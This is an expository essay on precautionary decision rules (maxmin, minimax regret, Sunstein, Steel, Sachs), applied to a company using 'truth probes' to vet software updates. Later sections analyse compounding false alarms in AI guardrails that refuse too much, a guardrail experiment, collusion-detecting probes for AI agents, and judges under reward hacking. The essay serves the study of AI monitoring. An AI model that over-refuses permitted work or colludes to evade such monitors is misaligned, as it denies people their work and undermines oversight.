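Comparing worst cases also makes the decision sensitive to losses that happen whatever anyone does. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which a lake is dying for unclear reasons. Adding iron acetate might save it but would harm the animals that drink from it. The death of the lake counts as −12 and the harm to animals as −5. Scientists hold three opinions:

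| Opinion | Add iron acetate | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The treatment will save the lake | −5 | −12 |
| The lake will recover anyway | −5 | 0 |
| The lake will die anyway | −17 | −12 |

The worst-case rule favours doing nothing, whose worst outcome is −12, compared with −17 for the treatment. Minimax regret favours the treatment, because its largest regret is 5, compared with 7 for doing nothing. Hansson defends the worst-case choice because he thinks precaution means avoiding the worst outcomes. Chisholm and Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to forgone benefits.

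The opinion that the lake will die whatever anyone does still determines the worst-case choice. If the decision-makers leave the unavoidable death out of that row, its values become −5 with iron acetate and 0 without it. The worst case of adding iron acetate is then −5, and the rule favours adding it.

The company could face the same difficulty. Suppose the hole is real even if the update is harmful, and such an update would leave it open. Both actions then lose a further 8 when the update is not safe. Installing is worth −12.3 under probe B, while holding is worth −8 under both probes, so a company using maxmin now holds. Averaging and minimax regret still favour installing, because they depend only on the difference in value between the two actions in each case. Before using maxmin, the company therefore has to decide which unavoidable losses to count.

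### Randomized and partial actions

With the original payoffs, the company can do better than −6.7 by leaving the decision partly to chance. Let q be the probability that it installs the update:

- expected value if the update is safe = q − 8(1 − q) = 9q − 8
- expected value if the update is not safe = −10q
- the two are equal when 19q = 8, so q is about 0.42

Installing with this probability has an expected value of about −4.2 whether or not the update is safe, so the value is the same under probe A, probe B and any other candidate.

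A single belief does match this policy, namely that the probability of safety is 10/19, or about 0.53, which is exactly the cost threshold. At that probability, installing and holding are both worth about −4.2, and so is every mixture of them. An opponent who wanted to leave the company as badly off as possible would choose this probability, because the company could then expect nothing better than −4.2. That is also the most the company can guarantee itself. The two figures are equal by the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved.

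A probability of 0.53 corresponds to a weight of about 35 percent on probe A. This weight comes from the costs and doesn't measure how credible the probe is. If L rose to 20, the matching belief would rise to about 0.69 without any new evidence about the update. The reason to choose 0.42 is that it protects the company against either probe being wrong. The belief doesn't justify that choice, because someone who held it would be indifferent between all the mixtures.

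That protection ends once the company draws lots. If the result is to install, the lowest expected value is −6.7 again, and a company that still uses maxmin would want to draw again. So it has to commit to the result before drawing.

A staged rollout avoids this problem if losses and gains are proportional to the number of servers. Installing the update on 42 percent of them then yields about −4.2 whether or not the update is safe. However, attackers may need only one unprotected server. In that case, installing a safe update on only some servers would not prevent the loss of 8, and the partial rollout would be worth about −7.4 under probe A, worse than installing everywhere.

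Another partial action is to try the update on one isolated server, which provides information as well as limiting the damage. Another option is to switch off the vulnerable feature while engineers examine the update. If switching it off meant a certain loss of 3, maxmin would rank it above installing, holding or drawing lots. So would averaging, if the pooled probability of safety were between about 0.38 and 0.64.

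### Sunstein's objection

A well-known objection to the precautionary principle is that every option carries some risk. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein raises it in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) against strong versions of the principle, which require regulation whenever a risk is possible, whatever the cost. He argues that these versions forbid every course of action, including inaction. He accepts weaker versions, which hold only that a lack of certainty is no excuse for doing nothing.

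The strong precautionary principle, Sunstein wrote in *Precautions & nature* (2008), "bans what it simultaneously mandates". Strict testing of new medicines, for example, protects patients from harmful drugs but delays drugs that could save them. Giving up nuclear power may mean burning more coal. A strict limit on arsenic in drinking water may make the public supply so expensive that people dig private wells, which can contain even more arsenic. Spending money may also be dangerous, because it leaves people poorer. Sunstein cites a disputed estimate of one death for every $7.25 million spent on regulation, which would mean that a $200 million precaution could cause almost 30 deaths.

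The objection defeats any rule that rejects every action whose worst case is bad enough. If the company rejects actions with an expected value below −5 under at least one candidate probe, it has to reject installing because of probe B and holding because of probe A. A guardrail that blocks any action with an estimated probability of harm above 0.5 would also block both, since the highest estimates are 0.70 for installing and 0.95 for holding. The company can exempt inaction from the check so that one option remains, but the check would then not count the possible harm from leaving the hole open.

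Maxmin does not have this problem, because it ranks the actions, so one always scores highest unless there is a tie. But it is closely related to a veto. If the company lowers its limit from −5 to −7, only installing meets it. The strictest limit that either action meets is −6.7, the maxmin value of installing. Randomizing would meet even a limit of −5, but with a limit of −4 the company would have to reject installing, holding and every mixture of the two.

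Sunstein distinguishes the precautionary principle from maximin, which he criticizes on other grounds. He worries that maximin directs too much effort towards the most uncertain risks, and he thinks gathering information is often better than responding to the worst case. In *Maximin* (2020), he calls the rule a terrible idea for regulation in general because it is likely to reduce well-being, although he finds it attractive in some special cases. These objections concern the harmful effects of comparing worst cases and do not show that doing so gives contradictory advice.

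The worry about misdirected effort applies to truth probes too. Suppose both probes give a second update a 0.60 probability of being safe. Its average probability of harm is 0.40, slightly higher than the disputed update's 0.375, but the disputed update has the higher worst-case probability, 0.70. A company that ranks updates by their worst case would send the disputed one to its engineers first. That may still be a good use of their time, because a label on a disputed update also helps show which probe deserves more weight.

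### Steel's reply

Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, takes the threat of contradiction seriously and finds several common answers to it inadequate. Requiring a minimum standard of evidence doesn't help if the evidence for the precaution's own harms also meets that standard. Considering only one danger at a time doesn't help either. The philosopher Per Sandin suggests that giving antibiotics before surgery is precautionary with respect to infection, whatever its effect on resistant bacteria. Steel replies that doctors deciding on best practice have no good reason to ignore resistance.

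Steel's own solution starts from the idea that the principle has many versions. Each version specifies a kind of harm, a standard of evidence and a precaution that people should take when both conditions are met. He adds two requirements:

- Consistency: the version that recommends a precaution must not also recommend against it.
- Efficiency: among the precautions that can be recommended consistently, people should prefer the less costly.

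A review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* describes how Steel applies this to climate change. He considers its possible effects catastrophic because many millions of people could suffer severe harm. An effective carbon tax might reduce world output by 1 to 3.5 percent by 2050, which he does not consider catastrophic. A version of the precautionary principle that applies only to catastrophes can therefore recommend the tax without also ruling it out.

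Requiring consistency rules out any version of the precautionary rule that forbids both of the company's options, but the company must still choose among the remaining versions. Suppose a version forbids any action that has at least a 50 percent chance of losing 5 or more under some candidate. It fails because it forbids both installing and holding. If the company raises the loss threshold to 10, the rule forbids only installing and therefore recommends holding. If the company keeps the loss threshold at 5 but raises the probability threshold to 80 percent, the rule forbids only holding and therefore recommends installing.

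Both revised versions are consistent, but they support opposite actions. Efficiency doesn't settle which version to follow, because the cost of each precaution depends on which probe is right. A related complaint in the review is that Steel leaves terms such as "catastrophic" too vague for people to judge whether a harm qualifies.

Steel has since defended a formal model of Paul Bartha's rule, which puts avoiding catastrophe before ordinary costs and benefits. The model compares the options' probabilities of catastrophe, which is meant to avoid the paralysis Sunstein describes.

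Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, argues that the model is too sensitive to where people draw the line for a catastrophe. He imagines a government that is about to reject a lockdown because its experts agree that the number of patients in intensive care will stay just below the catastrophic level. A maverick whom everyone trusts least then predicts one more patient, enough to reach that level. If the government gives his prediction any chance of being right, then under the model no economic benefit can justify avoiding the lockdown.

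A small change in the line that defines a catastrophe can also reverse the company's decision. With equal weights on the probes, installing has a 0.375 probability of losing 10, and holding has a 0.625 probability of losing 8. If a catastrophe means losing at least 8, the model ranks installing higher. If it means losing at least 9, the model ranks holding higher, because holding cannot cause a catastrophe. Stefánsson argues that a vague line is no better, because it can lead to circular choices or leave no permissible option. He accepts that the model may still be useful in practice when people cannot estimate probabilities precisely.

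### Sachs's reply

Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, objects that Sunstein attacks an extreme definition of the principle that few supporters would accept. On Sachs's definition, a serious threat creates a presumption in favour of regulation, and whoever proposes the risky activity has the burden of overcoming it. Legislators decide what the proposer must prove and could ask for evidence that the benefits exceed the costs, so the principle does not require proof that an activity has no risk.

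Medical licensing is one of Sachs's examples. It protects patients from untrained doctors, but it also limits the number of doctors, which may lead to deaths in places that have too few. All fifty US states nevertheless require a licence, and Sachs does not find that choice paralysing.

Legislators can also make exceptions where a precaution creates dangers of its own. The US Food and Drug Administration has faster procedures for some important new drugs, and the treaty that banned the insecticide DDT allows countries to keep using it against mosquitoes. The default can also be milder than a complete ban, since warnings or limits on where an activity takes place may be enough.

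The company could adopt a similar policy, holding ordinary updates until the supplier provides enough evidence of safety and using a faster procedure for updates that close a hole under attack. At L = 10, the costs in the example would justify requiring a safety probability of about 0.91 for an ordinary update and 0.53 for the urgent one. The policy is clear, but the company still has to decide how much to trust each probe when checking whether an update meets the standard.

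Sachs acknowledges that shifting the burden of proof doesn't suit dangers such as natural disasters and contagious diseases, which have no proposer who could carry it. The attackers in the example pose a similar problem, because the company can ask its supplier to prove that the update is safe but has no one to ask for proof that leaving the hole open is safe.

### Whether holding can be the default

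The most practical argument for holding by default is that the company can still install the update later. Suppose the hole costs 1 a day for eight days, and engineers can find out in one day whether the update is safe. If it is safe, the company loses 1 by waiting and then gains 1 by installing. If it is unsafe, the company loses nothing. Waiting for the test therefore guarantees a result of 0, far better than installing or holding without a test.

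If the test takes five days, the payoff is −4 for a safe update and 0 for a harmful one. The lowest expected value is −3.8, under probe A, which is better than the −4.2 from randomizing. If the test takes six days, the lowest expected value falls to −4.75 and randomizing is better. Waiting helps here because the company learns something in time to use it, whereas holding with no plan to investigate is still worth −7.6 under probe A.

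Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, notes that until 2023 the US government advised regulators to consider delay when they lacked data, but also warned that delay has costs. Sunstein adds that regulators often cannot compare those costs with the benefits of waiting, because they lack the information they are waiting for.

Reversibility can also favour installing the update. The company may be able to roll back a bad update but not a theft of customer data, in which case the harm from holding the update is harder to undo. According to the review of Steel's book, he seems to treat damage as irreversible if recovery takes a long time, which raises the question of how long is too long. A company that wants a default based on reversibility has to answer that question for both installing and holding.

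The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also cites Stephen John's moral view that a government's duty not to harm people outweighs its duty to do good. By analogy, installing a harmful update might seem worse than failing to stop an attack. Steel objects to using this distinction to justify regulation, because a regulation is itself an action, and the duty not to harm covers any damage it causes. The same could be true when a company sets up a monitor to block updates, especially if customers rely on the company to protect their data.

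Holding may also seem safer than it is. Sunstein attributes some of the appeal of precaution to loss aversion, people's tendency to dislike losses more than they like equal gains. People often judge outcomes against the present situation, so harm from a change feels like a loss, while a benefit they miss by changing nothing does not. The company would make this mistake if it recorded the damage from a bad update as a loss of 10 but treated the 8 it could lose through the open hole as a missed benefit.

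## How repeated caution adds up

Sunstein's objection concerns a single decision in which every option carries some risk. Repetition creates another problem. If a company runs the same cautious check thousands of times, a false-alarm rate that would be acceptable for one check can stop most of its work. Caution can build up across the probes that check a step, the steps of a task, and the figures that go into one estimate of risk.

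### More probes on the same step

Suppose the company divides its server maintenance into small steps and checks each step with truth probes. It sets each probe's threshold so that the probe objects to 5 percent of harmless steps. Under the any-objection rule, a step goes ahead only if no probe objects. If the probes' false alarms are independent, then with n probes:

- probability of blocking a harmless step = 1 − 0.95ⁿ

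One probe blocks 5 percent of harmless steps. Five such probes block 22.6 percent if their errors are independent and a flag from any one of them blocks the step. The share falls to 5 percent if all five always flag the same harmless steps, and rises to 25 percent if no two ever flag the same one.

Extra probes also catch more harmful steps. If each probe independently catches 60 percent of them, five together catch about 99 percent. But if one step in 100 is harmful, the four extra probes are worth using only if a miss is at least 45 times as bad as a false alarm.

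Real alarms often partly overlap. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) describes two alarms for detecting when a robot is failing at a task, and flags a run if either goes off. One alarm assesses the current camera images, and the other predicts the result of the robot's next movements. In one test with the OpenVLA control system, the camera alarm went off in 14 of 75 successful runs and the prediction alarm in 13. Together they flagged 21. Independent alarms with the same rates would flag about 25 on average, and completely overlapping ones would flag 14.

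Adding the camera alarm to the prediction alarm caught four more of the 75 failed runs but also raised eight more false alarms. With another control system, π0, it caught nine more of 60 failures and added only one false alarm in 90 successful runs. These counts come from a single training run of the monitor, but they show that the number of false alarms added by a second alarm can differ greatly from one setting to another.

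### More steps in the same task

Suppose a maintenance task has 20 harmless steps and stops as soon as the monitor blocks one. If false alarms are independent from step to step, the task has about a 36 percent chance (0.95²⁰) of finishing with one probe. With five independent probes, all 100 checks have to pass, and the chance falls to 0.6 percent.

| Harmless steps in the task | Finishes with one probe | Finishes with five independent probes |
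|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 77% |
| 5 | 77% | 28% |
| 20 | 36% | 0.6% |

Correlation helps here too, but it concentrates the false alarms in certain tasks. A probe might react to something present throughout a task, such as an unusual programming style. In the extreme case, 95 percent of harmless tasks finish without a false alarm, and the other 5 percent never finish, however often the company retries them. The overall figure looks much better, but a team that writes code in that style may be unable to release anything.

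### More cautious figures in the same estimate

Caution can also build up before the company applies any decision rule. To estimate the damage from a harmful update, it might multiply the number of servers affected, the hours each is down, the customers per server and the hourly cost per customer. A cautious analyst might use a high value for all four.

Bogen (1994), in *A Note on Compounded Conservatism*, describes what happens when analysts combine several upper estimates in this way. If each input is at a given percentile of its own distribution, the result is at a higher percentile of the overall risk. Bogen illustrates this with lognormal factors, which are quantities whose logarithms follow the normal, bell-shaped distribution. Multiplying the factors means adding their logarithms, which makes the effect easy to calculate. Let the four factors be independent, and let σ be the standard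 deviation of each one's logarithm:

- each factor's 95th percentile is 1.645σ above its median on the logarithmic scale
- four of these add up to 6.58σ
- the standard deviation of the sum is √4 × σ = 2σ
- the estimate is therefore 6.58σ / 2σ = 3.29 standard deviations above the median, which is about the 99.95th percentile

The analyst may believe the damage has a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding the estimate, when the chance is about 1 in 2,000.

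*Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Cullen, 1994) also measures the effect as the ratio of the cautious estimate to the overall risk at the intended percentile. If one standard deviation multiplies or divides each factor by 2, the estimate in this example is almost ten times the true 95th percentile. Cullen reanalysed five published simulations and found that caution compounded dramatically in some and less in others. One possible reason is that some factors are more uncertain than others. If the standard deviation of one factor's logarithm is ten times that of each of the other three, the same procedure reaches only about the 98th percentile, because almost all the uncertainty comes from that factor.

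A company using maxmin can make a similar mistake with its probes. Suppose probe A gives a 5 percent chance that an update has a fault and an 80 percent chance that a fault would spread, while probe B gives 70 and 20 percent. The probability of a spreading fault is then 0.04 under probe A and 0.14 under probe B. If the company takes the worse figure at each stage, it gets 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56, four times the higher estimate. To apply maxmin to these two candidates, it should calculate the full probability under each probe and then take the worse result, 0.14. Using 0.56 makes sense only if probe B could be right about faults and probe A about how they spread.

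### How cautious estimates misdirected regulation

Cautious estimates can put risks in the wrong order if they inflate some risks more than others. *The Perils of Prudence* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1986) argued that US agencies inflated risks unequally. The Environmental Protection Agency tended to choose the more alarming assumption at each stage of a cancer assessment. An assessor who doubles each of five independent factors overstates the expected risk by a factor of 32. For one dry-cleaning fluid, experts tried two values for each of three factors, and the highest estimate was 35,000 times the lowest. The agency's usual method would have produced a figure at the top of that range.

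Suppose substance A is twice as dangerous as substance B, but the agency overstates the risk from A by a factor of 2 and the risk from B by a factor of 10. B then appears 2.5 times as dangerous as A. If the two are competing pesticides and the agency bans B, farmers will use more of A, and the total risk may rise.

Relying on the most sensitive animal species tested was one source of unequal inflation. The more species researchers tested, the more dangerous a substance tended to look. The any-objection rule has the same bias, because an update checked by ten probes is more likely to meet an objection than an equally safe one checked by two.

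Nichols and Zeckhauser's main example is the agency's 1985 decision to reduce lead in petrol. The agency estimated that this might prevent 5,000 deaths a year from cardiovascular disease and that the benefits were at least three times the costs. Critics objected that petrol with less lead would probably contain more benzene, which causes cancer. The benzene estimate was extrapolated from workers whose exposure was more than 1,000 times the usual level. The lead estimate included only effects that studies had found at or near current exposure, and its figures for adults covered only white men aged 40 to 59, so comparing the two estimates made lead look less harmful than it was.

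The agency reduced the lead anyway. Even the inflated benzene risk was small, and further analysis suggested that benzene emissions would actually fall. Unequal caution could have caused a bad decision in this case, but it did not. Nichols and Zeckhauser cite a review by John Morrall as evidence of actual waste. Morrall found that rules against cancer risks tended to cost much more per life saved than safety rules. Cautious estimates may be only part of the reason, since Congress sometimes required agencies to remove a cancer risk completely.

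In his defence of conservatism for the National Academies, Adam Finkel replies to the charge that repeated caution compounds. When a quantity is very uncertain and cannot be negative, a few very high possible values pull its average far above its median. If the standard error is a factor of 10 in either direction, the average is about 14 times the median and the 90th percentile about 19 times. With a factor of 25, the average almost equals the 95th percentile. Multiplying several 95th percentiles may then barely overstate the average risk, and would understate it if the uncertainty were even greater.

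The reply is correct, but it applies only when every factor is extremely uncertain. If each of the four lognormal factors has a standard error of a factor of 2, the product of their 95th percentiles is about 37 times the average. The excess disappears only when the standard error reaches a factor of about 27. Estimates of cancer risk did routinely differ by factors of 100 or more, but a probe's score has much less room for this kind of error. For example, a probability of harm of 0.30 can be too low by a factor of at most about 3.3.

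Finkel accepts that conservatism can misrank risks. He suggests stating the degree of caution openly, keeping it roughly constant across assessments, and using separate central estimates for ranking. He also notes that experts still disagreed about whether the agency's estimates were too high overall, since some thought its methods mixed cautious assumptions with incautious ones. A company could follow his advice by using the worst probe's score to decide which updates to hold and the average score to decide which ones its engineers should examine first.

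### The exploding-bandit experiment

Bengio and colleagues tested guardrails based on their harm bound in a simulated game where caution is repeated at every step. The game is a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among ten arms without knowing how much reward each one gives on average. If a reward exceeds a certain level, the bandit explodes and the game ends. The researchers wanted to imitate a situation where the goal, such as profit, conflicts with safety.

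Each arm has ten visible features, each either present or absent. A hidden list, drawn at random for each game, determines which features are rewarded. An arm's average reward is the number of rewarded features it has, and rewards vary around this average with a standard deviation of 1. The agent starts by treating all 1,024 possible lists as equally probable and updates these probabilities after each reward. It chooses arms at random but favours those with a higher expected reward. The bandit explodes when a reward exceeds the average reward typical of a game's best arm, so the arms with the highest average rewards are also the most likely to cause an explosion.

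The guardrail checks every arm before each choice, and the game ends if it rejects all ten. The researchers compared four guardrails over 10,000 games of up to 25 steps, using several different limits:

- The worst-case guardrail uses the highest estimate among the theories that pass the cut-off α.
- The single-theory guardrail uses the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and harm probability.
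- The averaging guardrail weights every theory's estimate by its posterior probability.
- The cheating guardrail uses the hidden list itself, to show what perfect knowledge would achieve.

The results for the worst-case guardrail depended strongly on α. With α near 0, the set contained many theories, and usually at least one predicted an explosion. The guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. This happened even with a high limit, because the highest estimate tended to be well above the true probability. With α near 1, the guardrail rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. Taking more risk increased the reward up to a point, but with a limit of 10 percent, so many games ended early that the reward began to fall.

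For intermediate values of α, the worst-case guardrail performed much like the averaging one, sometimes with more explosions and less reward, sometimes the reverse. The single-theory guardrail was about as cautious as the worst-case guardrail with a low α. The single-theory guardrail relies on assumptions that the game violates, including that observations are independent.

The experiment gives no clear reason to prefer the worst case to an average, but its design favours averaging. The hidden list is equally likely to be any of the 1,024 possibilities, so the agent's prior is exactly right. The committee argument for the worst case is about cases where the correct theory has too little weight, which the game does not test.

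Raising α to avoid constant refusals can also lead the guardrail to underestimate danger, a problem that the average results partly hide. When the researchers looked separately at actions with a true harm probability of 50 percent, they found that a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated the danger of these actions, even though it often overestimated the danger of safer ones. The formal guarantee doesn't help at such settings, because with 1,024 equally probable lists it provides no information once α is above about 0.001.

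Even with perfect knowledge, the cheating guardrail also allowed many explosions when the limit was 10 percent, because small risks accumulate just as false alarms do. If each action has a 10 percent chance of causing harm, the chance of harm at least once in 25 actions is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93 percent. To keep that chance below 5 percent, the agent could accept a risk of only about 0.2 percent per action. A long task therefore needs a much stricter limit on the risk of each action than a single-action task does, which leads to more refusals.

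### Refusing a free label

Using maxmin can rule out the obvious response to too many refusals, which is to gather more evidence. A person using maxmin may refuse evidence even when it is free, as the urn example from Al-Najjar and Weinstein showed. The same can happen with truth probes.

Suppose the company knows that an update has one bug, which could be in the billing, login or search module. Both probes assign billing a probability of one third. Probe A assigns the remaining two thirds to search, and probe B assigns it to login. The company can apply only one of two patches, and fixing the bug is worth 10.

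| | Bug in billing | Bug in login | Bug in search | Value under A | Value under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 3.33 |
| Patch 2 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 6.67 | 6.67 |

Under maxmin, the company chooses patch 2, which is worth 6.67 whichever probe is right. An engineer then offers a free and completely reliable label for the claim "the bug is in search". If the claim is true, both patches work. If it is false, probe A gives billing a probability of 1, while probe B gives billing one third and login two thirds. The lowest value of patch 1 is then 3.33 and the lowest value of patch 2 is 0, so the company would switch to patch 1.

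Before hearing the label, the company values that outcome at only 3.33. It therefore refuses the label, like the person betting on the urn, and would even pay up to 3.33 to avoid hearing it. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think anyone who behaves like this should be embarrassed. They find it especially odd because the usual reason for ambiguity aversion is a lack of reliable information.

Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that the company does not dislike information, but that accepting the label also takes away its ability to keep to patch 2. If it could commit to patch 2 in advance, the label would do no harm, and both options would be worth 6.67. With full commitment, free information can never make a person worse off, because they can always commit to ignoring it.

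Siniscalchi also points out that the information in Al-Najjar and Weinstein's example is useless even to someone who can commit. He changes the example so that the information becomes useful. In the company's case, this means letting patch 2 repair only the login module. Without the label, the best guaranteed value is 3.33, from patch 1. With the label, the company could plan to use patch 1 if the bug is in search and patch 2 if it isn't, which is worth 6.67. But if it cannot commit, it will choose patch 1 either way and get 3.33, the same as without the label.

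Al-Najjar and Weinstein anticipated an appeal to commitment. They accept that a smoker may sensibly throw away cigarettes, because the craving is a physical fact. They argue that a way of making decisions is different, since a person who dislikes its results can change it. Siniscalchi thinks this argument only expresses their own preference for consistency over time. A company has a practical advantage over the smoker, because it can write the choice of patch into its deployment software before the engineer reports. It must then be willing to apply patch 2 even when patch 1 would be the maxmin choice.

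Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, rejects the calculation behind the refusal. He argues that deciding to receive information can immediately change what a person believes, so each option should be valued using the beliefs the person would have after choosing it. He proves that a maxmin chooser whose plans are consistent in this sense refuses information only if accepting it would mean losing other information they expected to receive.

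In Hill's example, an investor expects to learn whether a drug's performance in a trial was regular, and is offered news of whether it was bad. She always accepts if she will get both pieces of news, but may refuse if the offered news would replace the news she expected. Similarly, the company could have good reason to decline a label on the search module if the engineer would otherwise spend the time on a more useful test.

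Hill's solution fits people better than probes. It may require the company's set of probabilities to change as soon as the company accepts the offer, before it learns the result. A probe's score does not change because someone has ordered a test, so the company could use Hill's approach only if it treated the probabilities as its own judgement rather than simply as the outputs of its probes.

The problem arises only when a label changes the probes' answers to the question at hand and leaves them further apart on what matters. A label on a different update normally leaves both scores for the current update unchanged. If such a label removes a candidate from the set, the lowest expected value of each action cannot fall.

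### Calibrating the combined alarm

The most direct way to limit the buildup of false alarms is to set thresholds based on the whole monitor's false-alarm rate instead of each probe's. If five probes are independent, the company can keep the combined rate at 5 percent per step by allowing each probe about 1 percent. To keep the combined rate at 5 percent for a whole 20-step task, the company can allow each probe only about 0.05 percent per step. Such strict thresholds miss more harmful steps, and they are stricter than necessary when the probes' false alarms overlap.

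Measuring the overlap is better than guessing it. The company can run all the probes on a collection of harmless tasks, put their scores on a common scale, and record the most alarming score from any probe at any step of each task. With 99 such tasks, it would set the threshold at the 95th-lowest of these scores. A new harmless task then has at most a 5 percent chance of exceeding the threshold, provided the task resembles those 99.

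The robot monitor's camera alarm was more accurate when its threshold accounted for the whole run. When Liu and colleagues set the threshold separately for each moment of a run, the alarm's balanced accuracy with OpenVLA was 62 percent. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failed runs the alarm flags and the share of successful runs it does not flag. When they set the threshold using each run's largest deviation, balanced accuracy rose to 74 percent, but the warning came later, on average 45 percent of the way through a failed run instead of 15 percent. They still calibrated the two alarms separately. In the OpenVLA test described earlier, they aimed for a false-alarm rate of 15 percent, and the alarms had rates of about 19 and 17 percent individually but 28 percent together.

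A fixed threshold can also raise more false alarms when the task changes. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, studied probes that look for secret collusion among AI agents. They set the threshold to flag at most 1 percent of honest discussions, then moved the monitor between committee discussions and code reviews without changing it. The monitor's AUROC stayed above 0.96, but its false-alarm rate rose to 2.5 percent in one direction and 4.0 percent in the other. Over 20 independent honest discussions, the chance of at least one false alarm is 18 percent at a rate of 1 percent and 56 percent at a rate of 4 percent. In another test, where no agent had secret instructions, the same threshold flagged 21 percent of one group of honest discussions and 28 percent of another.

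Mohsin and Rahman recommend resetting the threshold on honest examples of the new task, which requires no examples of collusion. This would suit the company, since most of its past updates were harmless. But setting a threshold for a very low false-alarm rate takes a lot of data. Even with 3,894 honest discussions, a rate of 0.1 percent means only about four false alarms.

Candidate truth probes are harder to calibrate because the company can set the threshold using only cases on which they agree. Five candidates will give nearly the same results during calibration, but may flag different steps when applied to cases that nobody can check. The company would expect a false-alarm rate of 5 percent and could get one much closer to 22.6 percent.

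### Choosing a policy for the whole sequence

Maxmin can be less cautious when it judges a series of actions together than when it judges each one separately. Suppose L = 1 and the company has two updates. Probe A gives the first a 0.95 probability of being safe and the second 0.30, while probe B gives 0.30 and 0.95. If the company judges the updates separately, the lowest expected value of each installation is −0.40, so it holds both. If it judges them together, installing both has an expected value of 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 under either probe, so it installs both.

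This works because each update gets its low score from a different probe. If probe B gave both updates 0.30, installing both would be worth −0.80 under that probe and the company would still hold. Gains and losses must also be additive. If one bad update could bankrupt the company, a gain on the other would not make up for it.

Planning for the whole sequence also assumes that the same probe is right throughout. If probe B could be right about the first update and probe A about the second, the worst case for installing both is −0.80. Hill's analysis implies that someone who knows what they will learn between decisions, and who wants to plan consistently, must include such combinations in their set of probabilities. Economists call such a set rectangular. With a rectangular set, the company avoids changing its mind halfway through, but it also loses the benefit of judging the two updates together.

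Without a rectangular set, the company may have to follow its plan when it would rather do something else. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that its later choices could then depend on money it has already spent. In one of their examples, a person can pay 3 to receive 10 if the ball from the urn is yellow. Someone who pays should plan to bet on red if the ball isn't yellow, and someone who doesn't pay should plan to bet on black. By the time they bet, both face the same choice with the same information, and the one who paid can't get the 3 back.

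A complete plan also requires knowing which decisions lie ahead. The company can realistically know this for a maintenance task with 20 listed steps, but not for every update it will ever receive. Stefánsson raised this difficulty about judging all risks together.

### Refusal budgets and mentors

Another option is to let the company's monitor hold at most two of every 100 updates, choosing those with the most alarming scores. This prevents a complete halt, but if five of the 100 are harmful, at least three will get through. An attacker could also use up both holds by submitting harmless updates that look suspicious.

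A limit on false alarms avoids both problems. Mohsin and Rahman's limit of 1 percent applies only to honest discussions, so any number of dishonest ones can raise an alarm. The company can similarly limit its total risk. If it accepts 5 percent over 25 steps, it could allow 2 percentage points for one especially valuable step and 0.125 for each of the other 24. That keeps the total within 5 percent only if the probabilities are reliable.

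Bengio and colleagues, citing 2020 work by Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter, suggest limiting excessive caution with a mentor who would show the agent how to act without causing harm. In the company's case, an experienced engineer could take over whenever the monitor flags a problem, so that a false alarm delays a task instead of ending it.

How much work this creates depends on the calibration. With five independent probes, each with a 5 percent false-alarm rate per step, the engineer would handle about 4.5 false alarms in every harmless 20-step task. If the company calibrated the combined alarm to 5 percent per task, only about one harmless task in 20 would need the engineer's help. Too many false alarms could also make the engineer careless. Nichols and Zeckhauser warned of this in regulation, where officials who know that risk estimates are inflated may start to discount them.

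A mentor is least useful when no person can tell whether a claim is true, which is when truth probes would be most valuable. But when an engineer can settle a claim with a few days' work, each claim that only some of the probes flag gives the company a labeled case where the probes disagree. As these labels accumulate, the company can drop the probes that keep raising false alarms, and the engineer will have to take over fewer steps.

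## Whether the candidate set contains the truth

Labels on disputed claims let the company drop bad probes, but this helps only if at least one of the probes it keeps tracks whether an update is safe. Suppose none does. Probe C tracks what a junior engineer would say about an update, probe D tracks what a senior engineer would say, and the update contains a back door that neither engineer would notice. Probe C assigns a probability of 0.98 to the claim that the update is safe, and probe D assigns 0.90.

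With the original payoffs and L = 5, installing is worth 0.88 using probe C's probability and 0.40 using probe D's. Installing beats holding under both probes, so the company installs whether it uses maxmin, averaging or minimax regret, and it loses 5. Maxmin switches to holding at a cost ratio of 9, compared with about 15.7 for averaging with equal weights. But that protection is accidental, because it comes from the senior engineer's general caution, and the company would treat a harmless update with the same scores the same way.

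Maxmin prevents a miss if one probe gives the false claim a low enough probability, for whatever reason. Averaging also requires the probes that give it a low probability to have enough weight. The committee of ten didn't meet that condition, because nine members outvoted the one who might be right.

### Errors that every candidate shares

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, worked out how much averaging helps when errors overlap. They studied language models that judge the quality of answers, but the algebra applies to any set of scores. Suppose each of J judges makes errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ. Then:

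- variance of the average error = σ² × [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J]

If the judges' errors are independent, averaging five judges cuts the variance from σ² to 0.2σ². With a correlation of 0.5 between errors, five judges cut it only to 0.60σ² and a hundred to 0.505σ², which is slightly worse than two independent judges. Adding more judges never brings the variance below 0.5σ².

Disagreement between judges doesn't reveal an error they all share, because a shared error moves all their scores together. Afrin and Shihab proved that the judges' scores alone cannot identify it. Suppose every judge adds a point for confident wording. The scores would be the same if confident answers really were a point better, so no analysis of the scores can distinguish the two cases. Distinguishing them requires further assumptions or an outside measure of quality, which Afrin and Shihab call an anchor.

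An anchor has its own errors, and when researchers subtract the same anchor from every judge's score, those errors look like errors that all the judges share. Using two anchors with independent errors solves this, and Afrin and Shihab suggest choosing different kinds, such as an exact check and a separate judge. The company could compare its probes with an automated proof for some updates and with an outside security review.

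### Label-free probes under harder conditions

Label-free probes do share errors in practice. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, by Callum Canavan and colleagues, tested three conditions that standard benchmarks usually lack:

- The data contain a feature that is more prominent than truth.
- The training examples are mostly true or mostly false.
- Some questions have no factual answer.

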